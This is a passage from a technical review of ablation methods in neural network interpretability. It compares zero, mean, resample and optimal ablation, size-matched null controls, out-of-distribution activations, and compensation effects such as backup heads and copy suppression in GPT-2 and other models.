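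Every replacement the proof covers removes everything the component conveyed about the particular input. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond the optimal gap to spoofing. In practice, they find a\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They measure the gap as a KL divergence from the intact model for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task.

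| Replacement | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the components in the same order. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its edited prompts minimize contradictions. Optimal ablation, which doesn't need a specially designed prompt pair, gives the closest ordering to that reference, and zero ablation gives the furthest.

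The quadratic model predicts that the optimal gap equals the mean gap and is half the resample gap. For the median component, the optimal gap is a third of the mean gap and less than a fifth of the resample gap. The averages depart further from the prediction, with an optimal gap about a twelfth of the mean gap. This suggests that the disagreement is worst for the components with the largest effects, which are the ones researchers usually write about. The average resample gap is also only 1.4 times the mean gap, where the model predicts a factor of two. Varying curvature and large shifts could both produce such departures. They could also explain why Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation hurt image classifiers more than zero ablation did, a result the quadratic model rules out.

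Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacements using the ordinary loss on general text. They ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads, with three random seeds, and added a method of their own, peak ablation, which uses a neuron's most common value. This avoids a weakness of the mean, which can fall between two peaks at a value that a neuron seldom takes. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the losses were:

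| Replacement | Mistral 7B (intact loss 1.89) | OPT 1.3B (intact loss 2.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2.35 | 2.93 |
| Mean | 2.43 | 3.09 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 3.19 |
| Activity on random tokens | 4.71 | 4.89 |
| Activity on generated text | 5.88 | 4.26 |

The effects of peak, mean and zero ablation differ by little more than the spread between seeds. The quadratic model would predict this for zero and mean ablation, because most of these neurons' activations are centered on zero. Resampling raised Mistral's loss by five to seven times as much as mean ablation did, while the quadratic model predicts a factor of two. Part of the excess probably comes from the donor inputs, which were random or machine-generated rather than drawn from the test data. Ablating half the attention neurons is also a large shift, and the quadratic model assumes small ones.

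### Does the ablation determine the task?

The replacement value can change which components a researcher thinks the model needs, as well as the effect size of a given component. Researchers often look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a task, and test it by ablating everything else. If the circuit is right, the model should still do the task.

Miller and colleagues repeated this test on the indirect object circuit. The original study had mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit and found that the model kept 87% of its logit difference between the two names. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, so the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing means with resampled values lowered the scores, and the drop was significant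 for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

To see which circuit was correct, Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves that information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. The connection looks essential under zero ablation because that destroys the information. Earlier work had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling but scored them against the circuit that zero ablation gives, and all three fell short. When Miller and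 colleagues had every algorithm ablate connections and scored them against the circuit that resampling gives, all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the correct circuit for a task depends on which ablation the researcher uses. In their example, zero ablation finds the indirect object circuit including the part that makes the model predict a name, while mean ablation finds the part that determines which name, given that a name comes next.

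In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that a clear enough question determines the right ablation. For example, someone who wants to know what it takes to produce the behavior from scratch should use zeros. The authors agreed that this was their point. Another reader observed that mean ablation over web text should remove the expectation of a name about as well as zeros do, so the dataset defines the task as much as the method does. The authors accepted this too.

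These replies settle the disagreement between zero and mean ablation, which remove different information, but not the one between mean and resample ablation, which both remove whatever varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant. Another reply is that both approximate the model's typical behavior over all the values the component might have taken. Mean ablation averages those values before running the model, while repeated resampling runs the model on each sampled value and averages the results. The two can differ greatly when later layers respond nonlinearly. One reason is spoofing, in which the inserted value points the model to a wrong answer. A model that has to name one of three sports would score 33% by guessing but could score 0% if each inserted value pointed to a wrong sport.

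*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly distinguishes inserting activity from another input, which "moves a contrast", from ablating weights, which "removes a level". The two kinds of experiment can give different results for the same component without either being wrong.

The choice of replacement value affects how much of a model can be pruned. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and removed each component whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a threshold. The task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With mean ablation, they could remove all but two of the 144 heads and still get 100% accuracy, though they kept every MLP block. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy fell sharply.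 They attribute this to the disruption that zeros cause in later layers. The result also fits Miller and colleagues' argument, since averages over acronym prompts preserve what those prompts share and so make the remaining heads' task easier.

Some findings hold when the replacement value changes. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block ranked highest among 24 groups of components for factual recall in GPT-2 small, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or activity from another prompt, although the effect sizes differed. But *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that the gradient-based scoring methods that do well when components are replaced with activity from other inputs do much less well under zero ablation. A claim about which component matters most is therefore safer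 than a claim about the size of its effect in nats, but even the ranking needs to be checked with a second replacement value.

### Can an optimized constant understate reliance?

The optimal gap is the smallest increase in loss that any input-independent replacement can produce, so it may understate the model's reliance on the component. Li and Janson defend it mainly by comparing optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation removes all information about the particular input, while a counterfactual prompt leaves some in place. If optimal ablation still does less damage, the reason can't be that it removes less information. But a trained constant could reduce the damage in other ways.

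A replacement constant chosen by gradient descent can supply information about the dataset. If every test sentence should be completed with a name, the constant can push the model towards names, perhaps more strongly than the component did. A varied dataset makes this harder. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson use one constant for all of a component's outgoing connections, because separate constants might add to the model's computing capacity.

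When the measure is the loss on actual tokens, the constant may correct some unrelated flaw in the model, as the slope term in Asiaee's formula allows, and Δ can even be negative. Measuring KL divergence from the intact model instead rules out a negative gap. A researcher who prefers the ordinary loss could train a constant offset on top of the intact component and use that model as the baseline, so that both models can benefit from such a correction. In either case, the researcher should train the constant on one set of text and test it on another.

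The most serious possibility is that the constant activates a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. Suppose one head supplies the right name on every input, and a second head takes over only when the first head's output has one unusual value. Zero and mean ablation may both miss that value, but gradient descent searches for constants that keep the loss low. If it finds this one, the optimal gap is close to zero even though the intact model uses the first head every time. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate unused mechanisms, but they think a model is unlikely to have many of them for a complex task because they waste capacity. This argument is less reassuring for the indirect object task, where the original study found backup heads that take over when the usual ones are ablated.

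Li and Janson's circuit results can also support either view. Under optimal ablation, circuits found by an algorithm had gaps only 29% smaller than those of same-sized circuits that researchers had worked out by hand on the indirect object task, and only 42% smaller on Greater-Than. Under the other ablation methods, algorithms found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built ones and gaps 70% to 85% smaller. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had inflated the hand-built circuits' gaps under those methods. But trained constants might also make up for whatever a circuit leaves out, which would shrink any circuit's gap. Scoring random circuits of the same size with trained constants would help to distinguish these explanations.

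Of the five readings of a large Δ, the optimal gap is evidence about irreplaceability, because it measures how well the rest of the model can do when the most helpful constant replaces the component's output. A large optimal gap is also good evidence that the model uses the component's information, although some spoofing may remain, since a component that normally conveys one exact fact may have no neutral replacement value. A size-matched null can help show how much any disturbance there would hurt. A small optimal gap is weak evidence against use. Reporting the mean gap on the same data helps with interpretation, because when the mean gap is large and the optimal gap is small, the mean gap may reflect spoofing, or the trained constant may have activated a substitute for the component.

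## How much of the damage would any disturbance of the same size cause?

Ablating a component removes what it computed, but it also shifts the residual stream by some distance at that depth. If the loss is sensitive to changes there, any shift of the same size would raise it, and a large Δ would reflect that sensitivity more than the component's contribution.

Let δ be the replacement value minus the component's normal activity, so that ablating the component adds δ to the stream. Under the quadratic approximation from the last section, the damage is ½ δᵀFδ, with *F* the curvature. A shift of the same length in a random direction does average damage of

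½ ‖δ‖² × tr(F) / D

where *D* is the number of channels (entries in the stream). This depends only on the length of the shift and the place where it enters. Suppose δ has a length of 10 and tr(F)/D is 0.002. A random shift then costs 0.10 nats. If the ablation costs 0.12 nats, a disturbance unrelated to the component would have cost nearly as much.

Researchers use a size-matched null to test how much of the damage any shift of the same size would cause. They scramble the shift δ so that it keeps its length but loses its relation to what the component computed. They then add the scrambled shift at the same place and compare the damage with that from the original ablation.

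### Scrambled shifts in a vision model

Kousar and Zia built size-matched nulls for MambaVision, an image classifier. Its later stages contain two kinds of mixer, which are blocks that move information between parts of the image. Attention mixers work as they do in a transformer, while Mamba mixers process the image in sequence and carry a running state. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six of each and correctly classifies 82.2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

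For each mixer, they replaced the output with its average over 256 images and recorded the accuracy lost. They then ran two nulls, which leave the mixer's output in place and add a scrambled δ:

- The **shuffled null** moves the values of δ to different channels, using the same permutation for every image and position. They averaged the results over ten permutations per mixer.
- The **sign-flip null** multiplies each channel of δ by +1 or −1 at random. Every channel keeps its usual magnitude, but about half of them keep their original value too, which makes this a weaker null.

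The content effect *C* is the accuracy under the null, a scrambled shift of the same size, minus the accuracy under the real ablation. A positive *C* means the real ablation lowers accuracy more than the null does.

Ablating a single mixer in MambaVision-T did between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points of damage. The shuffled nulls did about the same damage when applied to the same mixers, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The average *C* over the 12 mixers was −0.016 points, and its 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 was well inside the equivalence margin of ±0.10. Ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled null for only one mixer. The sign-flip null gave almost the same average *C*.

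The most damaging mixer to ablate, the first attention mixer of its stage, also received the largest shift, about 30% of the stream's length. Scrambled shifts did slightly more damage there than the ablation did, although the mixer would rank as the most important block in the model in an ordinary ablation study. Damage depended on the shift's location as well as its size. Shifts of about 19% of the stream's length did 0.58 points of damage at one attention mixer and 0.08 at one Mamba mixer. Mamba mixers always come before attention mixers within a stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether this sensitivity comes from the type of mixer or from its depth.

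### Models in which the content matters

A null that always matched the real damage would be useless, so Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. Some blocks from the three models, with accuracy losses in percentage points:

| Block | Real ablation | Shuffled null | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, most damaging mixer | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
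| MambaVision-T, last mixer | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.36 | 10.10 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |

Content had a significant effect in seven of DeiT-Small's 12 layers and eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks. Some of these effects are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel in the average, which is −0.11 points for DeiT-Small and +0.07 for Swin-T. A near-zero average is therefore weak evidence that content doesn't matter. For MambaVision, the evidence comes more from the individual mixers than from the average.

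Even those results need scaling, because a mixer that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point. Single ablations cost 0.34 points on average in MambaVision-T, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore also computed a content share,

R = √( sum of C² over blocks / sum of damage² over blocks )

with a correction for sampling noise. The share was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T, and what sets it apart is mainly how little it loses when any one block is gone.

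The choice of metric also changes the result. Nearly every mixer in MambaVision-T had a significant content effect when measured by the log-probability of the correct class instead of accuracy. Ablating the first four Mamba mixers did more damage than their size-matched nulls, while ablating the last two attention mixers did less. The nulls reproduced the changes in the correct class's rank, so these differences reflect shifts in confidence. A researcher who measured only log-probability would have concluded that content mattered in almost every mixer.

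The content effect also depends on the test images. Adding noise to them raised the first Mamba mixer's content effect from +0.08 to +4.07 points and lowered the most damaging attention mixer's from −0.16 to −4.02 points.

### Removing a whole group of blocks

Removing all six Mamba mixers from MambaVision-T caused a drop of 3.9 points, and removing all six attention mixers caused a drop of 20.6. These drops are 3.7 and 7.0 times the sum of the drops from removing each mixer alone. Across the three sizes of MambaVision, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

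Scrambled shifts might compound in the same way if they point in similar directions. Under the quadratic approximation, two equal shifts in the same direction do four times the damage of one, because their combined length doubles, while two perpendicular shifts do only twice the damage. Shuffling each block separately destroys any alignment between the shifts, so Kousar and Zia also ran a null that preserves it by using one permutation for all the blocks in a stage.

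| Accuracy lost (points) | All Mamba mixers | All attention mixers |
|---|---|---|
| Real ablation | 3.90 | 20.58 |
| Null with shared permutations | 1.80 | 7.81 |
| Null with separate permutations | 1.27 | 4.22 |

Alignment explains part of the compounding, but the real ablation did 2.1 and 12.8 points more damage than the aligned nulls. In the two larger models, the excess was between 1.6 and 8.0 points. The mixers' computation therefore matters a great deal, although removing them one at a time hardly shows it. Joint effects like this need their own theory, which a later section covers. The evidence is weaker for pairs of mixers, because aligned nulls reproduced nearly all the compounding in three of the four pairs that compounded most.

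Freezing a mechanism inside the Mamba mixers gave a similar pattern. Mamba adjusts how it updates its running state for each input. Fixing these adjustments at their average values did at most 0.23 points of damage in a single mixer, but 1.14 points in all six together. To check that freezing could detect a mechanism the model relies on, Kousar and Zia also tried it on mamba-130m, a small language model, using random token sequences, each shown twice in a row. The intact model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first. Freezing either of two adjustable quantities in all layers reduced this difference to less than half a nat.

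### What a language-model version would need

Apart from that check, these results concern image classifiers and mostly accuracy. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is

content effect in nats = Δ(real ablation) − average Δ(size-matched nulls)

on the same tokens. A study would need the equivalence margin and the rank measure described earlier.

A careful study would also need several scrambled versions of each shift. For Swin-T's first block, the content effect was 1.65 points with one permutation and 0.32 with ten. Language models often have a few channels with much larger values than the rest, and shuffling can move those values into channels whose values are normally small. Sign flips avoid this, so such a study would report both the permutation and sign-flip nulls.

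The average that defines δ should be computed on the same kind of text as the test uses. When Kousar and Zia tested MambaVision on larger images but kept the averages from smaller ones, a content effect of 0.23 points disappeared. The mismatched averages had added an irrelevant shift to both the ablation and the null.

Language models are probably more sensitive to disturbance in some places than in others. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) moved a model's state the same distance in a corrective direction at each of six layers. The model's margin improved by an average of 0.023 at layer 40 and 0.465 at layer 54. Those directions carried useful information, so the difference may not reflect sensitivity alone. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) isolates sensitivity better by adding random noise, scaled to each channel's normal variation, and measuring the rise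 in validation loss. The input to the last matrix of the MLP blocks tolerated less noise than the input to the attention blocks' output matrix. Later layers can also be less sensitive. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), they shrank an injected disturbance, and injections close to the end did not influence the output.

### Random components as controls

Language-model studies more often compare an ablation with ablations of randomly chosen components. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on lists of four words followed by the first three again, which the model should complete with the fourth. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 lists, then measured their effects again on another 100. Zeroing one of the chosen heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and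 random sets from the same layers averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412.

Chance and depth therefore can't explain the effect of these heads. The size of the shift might explain it, because Huang matched the number of heads and their layers but not how far each head moves the residual stream. It is also unclear whether the heads specialize in copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but in a larger rerun the gap fell to 0.056 nats and random heads often matched it.

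Huang found a bug in existing code that provides an accidental control. The code was supposed to zero one head's output, but it zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads together. This disturbed the right layer without removing any particular head. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of correct ablations, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. So in this model the layer alone doesn't determine the damage, although the two disturbances also differed in size.

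Random controls for whole layers are harder to interpret because one trial can dominate the average. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has six layers with ordinary attention and 18 with a linear kind that needs less computation. Removing the six ordinary attention layers raised the loss from 2.03 to 6.44 nats, a perplexity of 625. Removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, but one of those trials included the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so the ordinary attention layers look more dispensable than random layers only if that one trial is counted.

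The first layer also changes the stream far more than the others do, by about twice the length of the incoming stream, compared with about half for an average layer. Matching the number of layers therefore did not match the size of the disturbance. Averaging perplexities instead of losses also gave one trial nearly all the weight. In the control for the 18 linear layers, the random sets largely overlap with the target, because any 18 of the model's 24 layers must include at least 12 linear ones.

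Benchmark scores could not show whether targeted ablations did more damage than random ones. Average accuracy fell from 0.48 to about 0.20 in every condition. Accuracy was at chance on several tasks, which left little room for one ablation to score worse than another.

Zeroing the same number of weights does not guarantee a disturbance of the same size. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across languages in six models. They tested how well the models' activity predicted brain scans of people listening to stories, and used a model with the same number of randomly chosen weights zeroed as a control. They chose the important weights by multiplying each weight by its gradient, which favors large weights, so zeroing random weights would tend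 to make a smaller disturbance. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the chosen weights raised the loss by about 13 nats. A natural control would be another lesion that raises the loss as much, to test whether any model this badly damaged predicts brain activity poorly.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, come close to that design. They zeroed parts of attention and MLP matrices in five models of about a billion parameters, and scored the generated text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They compared lesions only when the model, layer and share of weights removed were the same. MLP lesions more often produced vague or off-topic text, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and word form. The difference remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain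 it. They interpret such lesions as stress tests rather than evidence of a component's normal function.

Random controls also need enough draws. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), the results varied by 5.3% between choices of units when the lesion added noise and by 23.6% when it set the units to zero.

### Which random direction?

A random replacement with the same length as the original state can still change that state more than the ablation it is meant to control for. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces a language model's state at one token with either the state from a matched prompt or a random direction scaled to the original state's length. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the original, so this replacement moves the state by about 1.4 times its length. If the matched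 state has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, it moves the state by only about 0.45 times its length. The random replacement would then move the state about three times as far, which under the quadratic approximation could by itself cause about ten times the damage.

The effect of a random shift also depends on how its direction is chosen. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than a random shift of the same length did, which suggested a defect in the autoencoders. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so that the shifts lay mostly along directions in which activations normally vary. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, these shifts changed the predictions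 about as much as the reconstructions did, so the apparent defect largely disappeared. The match was less close in other layers.

Models also seem to tolerate some kinds of disturbance better than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in six language models toward various directions while keeping their length constant. Small rotations had little effect, and larger ones had much more. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. Rotations toward directions for recognizable concepts, such as the average difference between sentences with "he" and "she", took effect at smaller angles than rotations toward mixtures of two such directions. Random directions did not take effect at smaller angles than their mixtures.

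A scrambled shift probably resembles a mixture of many concepts, which is the kind of disturbance that affects these models least. A positive content effect may therefore show only that the real ablation moved the stream along a direction that later layers respond to. It doesn't show that the component's information was useful on that input. A harder test would use a shift of the same length along another meaningful direction.

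### Activity that the model never produces

Both ablations and nulls can create activity unlike anything the model produces on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activity for one class of inputs fills a disc of radius *r* in two channels. Combining the first channel's value from the disc's rightmost point with the second's from its top gives a point 1.41*r* from the center, outside the disc. They prove that replacing channels this way will eventually produce activity outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the channels. They also found unnatural activity in practice with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

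Such a departure does no harm if it doesn't affect later computation. If *W* is the next weight matrix and *Wv* = 0, adding *v* to the activity doesn't change the output of *W*. To conclude that the loss is also unaffected, the change must have no effect on the rest of the network, including its normalization steps. The entropy neurons described earlier don't meet this condition because they act through the last layer norm.

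Damage can come from a pathway that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that outputs "A" when the sum of three units is positive. Adding the average difference between the two classes to an input of class B makes the network output "A", as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, the only active unit is one that no natural input activates, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognizes class A. An ablation that activated such a pathway could cause extra damage or, as with optimized constants, hide damage.

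An intervention can also look harmless on one dataset and change the model's answer in another context. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by training interventions to keep activity close to natural examples, but they stress that staying closer to them doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Someone who reports only the loss on a given dataset can ignore changes that don't affect it, but someone who claims to have found the units responsible has to account for them.

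### What each control can miss

| Control | What it matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Number removed | Depth and size of the shift |
| Random components from the same layers | Number and depth | Size of the shift |
| Random direction | Place and size | How strongly later layers respond to the direction |
| Shuffled shift | Place, size and the set of values | Large values may enter channels that are normally quiet |
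| Sign-flipped shift | Place, size and each channel's magnitude | Half the channels still carry the real shift |
| Output on another input | Place and the component's natural range | The shift is longer and may point to a wrong answer |

In DeiT-Small's first layer, mean ablation did 1.4 points of damage, while a shuffled shift of the same size did 10.1, about seven times as much. The shuffled shift was a bad null here, probably because it was more unnatural than the ablation. Kousar and Zia checked for this problem in MambaVision-T with the sign-flip null and with resample ablation. Resample ablation ranked the 12 mixers almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. It did 0.18 points more damage on average, as expected from a shift about 1.4 times as long.

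A null that does as much damage as the ablation also doesn't prove that the component's information was worthless. Mean ablation deletes the mixer's output, whereas the shuffled null keeps that output and adds interference. If each raises the loss by 0.20 nats, that point in the network may be sensitive to any shift, or the loss of useful information may happen to do as much harm as the interference. Such a coincidence is plausible for one component but much less so for 12 whose ranking the nulls reproduce. Even then, the large content effects for whole groups show that "mostly positional" describes the damage from single ablations, not the value of what the mixers compute.

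Optimal ablation, which minimizes spoofing, can help separate these cases. If the optimal gap is close to zero and a scrambled shift still does damage, the model is sensitive to disturbance at that point but can do without the component. If the optimal gap is large, the model has lost something that no constant could replace, however much damage the scrambled shift does.

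## How do other components compensate, and by how much?

When a researcher ablates a component, every later component receives a changed input, and some of them change their output in ways that offset the damage. The loss increase Δ includes this response, so it can be small even for a component that contributed a lot to the intact model's predictions.

### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an ablation. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when later components recompute from their changed inputs. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its output from the intact run.

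Most studies of compensation measure these effects on the logit of one token, or on the difference between two logits. Let *a* be the component's output, *ã* its replacement, *w* the direction that the unembedding reads for the token, and σ the divisor in the final normalization. Because the residual stream is a sum, holding σ at its intact value gives

direct effect = (a − ã) · w / σ

A positive value means that the ablation lowers the logit. The difference between the two effects is the compensation:

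compensation = direct effect − total effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

Measured compensation is a net figure. Some later components may depend on the ablated head's output and perform worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If breakage removes 0.4 logits and another head restores 0.4, the measured compensation is zero even though two components have responded strongly.

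### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered compensation while tracing how GPT-2 small does the indirect object task, where it must choose "Mary" over "John". They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the two names' logits. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads. Three heads stood out. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

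Ablating all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference between the names by only 5%, though it should have ruined the task. Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the ablated model, found new heads with direct effects, and selected the eight strongest as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like weaker name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two favored the subject, "John".

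GPT-2's training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout explained the backups. McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model trained without dropout, which showed that compensation doesn't require it.

"The Hydra Effect" tested a model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect, which includes how later layers respond, was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the answer. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break later components. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while other attention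 layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Late MLP blocks also compensated. In the intact model they lowered the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23 the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, but this figure measures how predictable the response was rather than how much of the logit it restored. After layer 13, compensation was always partial on average.

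Early layers, by contrast, had large total effects and almost no direct effect. They mainly process information that later layers use.

### Suppression that stops

Wang and colleagues had also found two heads that lower the logit of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. Ablating everything the head does except this mechanism preserved 76.9% of its effect, measured by KL divergence.

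Copy suppression produces compensation without any component taking over the function of the ablated heads. When the name movers are intact, they promote "Mary" and the suppression heads partly counteract them. When the name movers are ablated, there is less to suppress, so the logit difference falls by less than the name movers had contributed. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and compared each later head's contribution before and after. The two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

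When the name movers copy a name, suppression heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup copying. Suppression and backup heads also seem to respond to different signals. Removing only the direction in the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's logit had little effect on most backup heads.

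Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. Once head 7 in layer 10 has suppressed a word, the second suppression head, in layer 11, tends to suppress it less. Ablating the first head therefore often makes the second suppress more.

### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation occurs outside such narrow tasks. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, using a million tokens of general training text for most of the smaller models. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Other components compensated for many heads in later layers, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation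 to the damage from ablation.

Part of this compensation comes from the final normalization. Let *S* and *S′* be its divisors before and after the ablation. If nothing else changes, the right token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. The divisor then falls from S to S′, which scales up what remains of every logit. With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct effect.

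For one late head in Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this as a rough figure, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

Normalization can restore much of the right token's logit without restoring the prediction, because it raises the logits of wrong tokens too. Suppose a wrong token in the example has a logit of 14, to which the head contributes nothing. After ablation, that logit rises to 14.28 while the right token's falls to 14.79, so the margin between them shrinks from 1.00 to 0.51. Normalization has repaired 58% of the damage to the right token's logit but only 2% of the damage to the margin.

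Rushing and Nanda also traced compensation to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. They call this effect anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP block has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens, though which neuron this was varied between prompts.

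### Where the repair comes from

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turned these mechanisms into an accounting identity for the indirect object task. They ablate "retrieval heads", a group that includes the name movers, and measure the logit difference between the two names:

H = D − R − B − N

- **D**, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads have lost.
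- **R** is the suppression released, or how much less the copy-suppression heads lower the answer's margin.
- **B** is the backup response, the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks.
- **N** is the change due to the final normalization.
- **H** is the harm that remains at the output.

The first four terms account for the last to within 0.004 logits in GPT-2 XL. When Gupta and colleagues set that model's ten strongest retrieval heads to zero, the other components restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the backup response, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The suppression heads lowered the margin by 0.41 logits in the intact model, so the ablation removed most of their suppression.

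Compensation also occurs when the damaged heads stay active. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision using a deliberately poor method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

Harm was estimated at the same deficit of 0.5 logits in six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, ending about 0.05 above its normal margin. The 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 below its normal margin.

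These figures are in logits, not nats, and the same change in margin can have very different effects on the loss. Suppose the right name has a probability of 50% and a margin of 4.3 logits over the wrong name. If the margin shrinks by 0.38 because the right name's logit falls, the loss rises by 0.21 nats. If it shrinks because the wrong name's logit rises, the loss rises by only 0.003 nats, since the wrong name starts with a probability below 1%.

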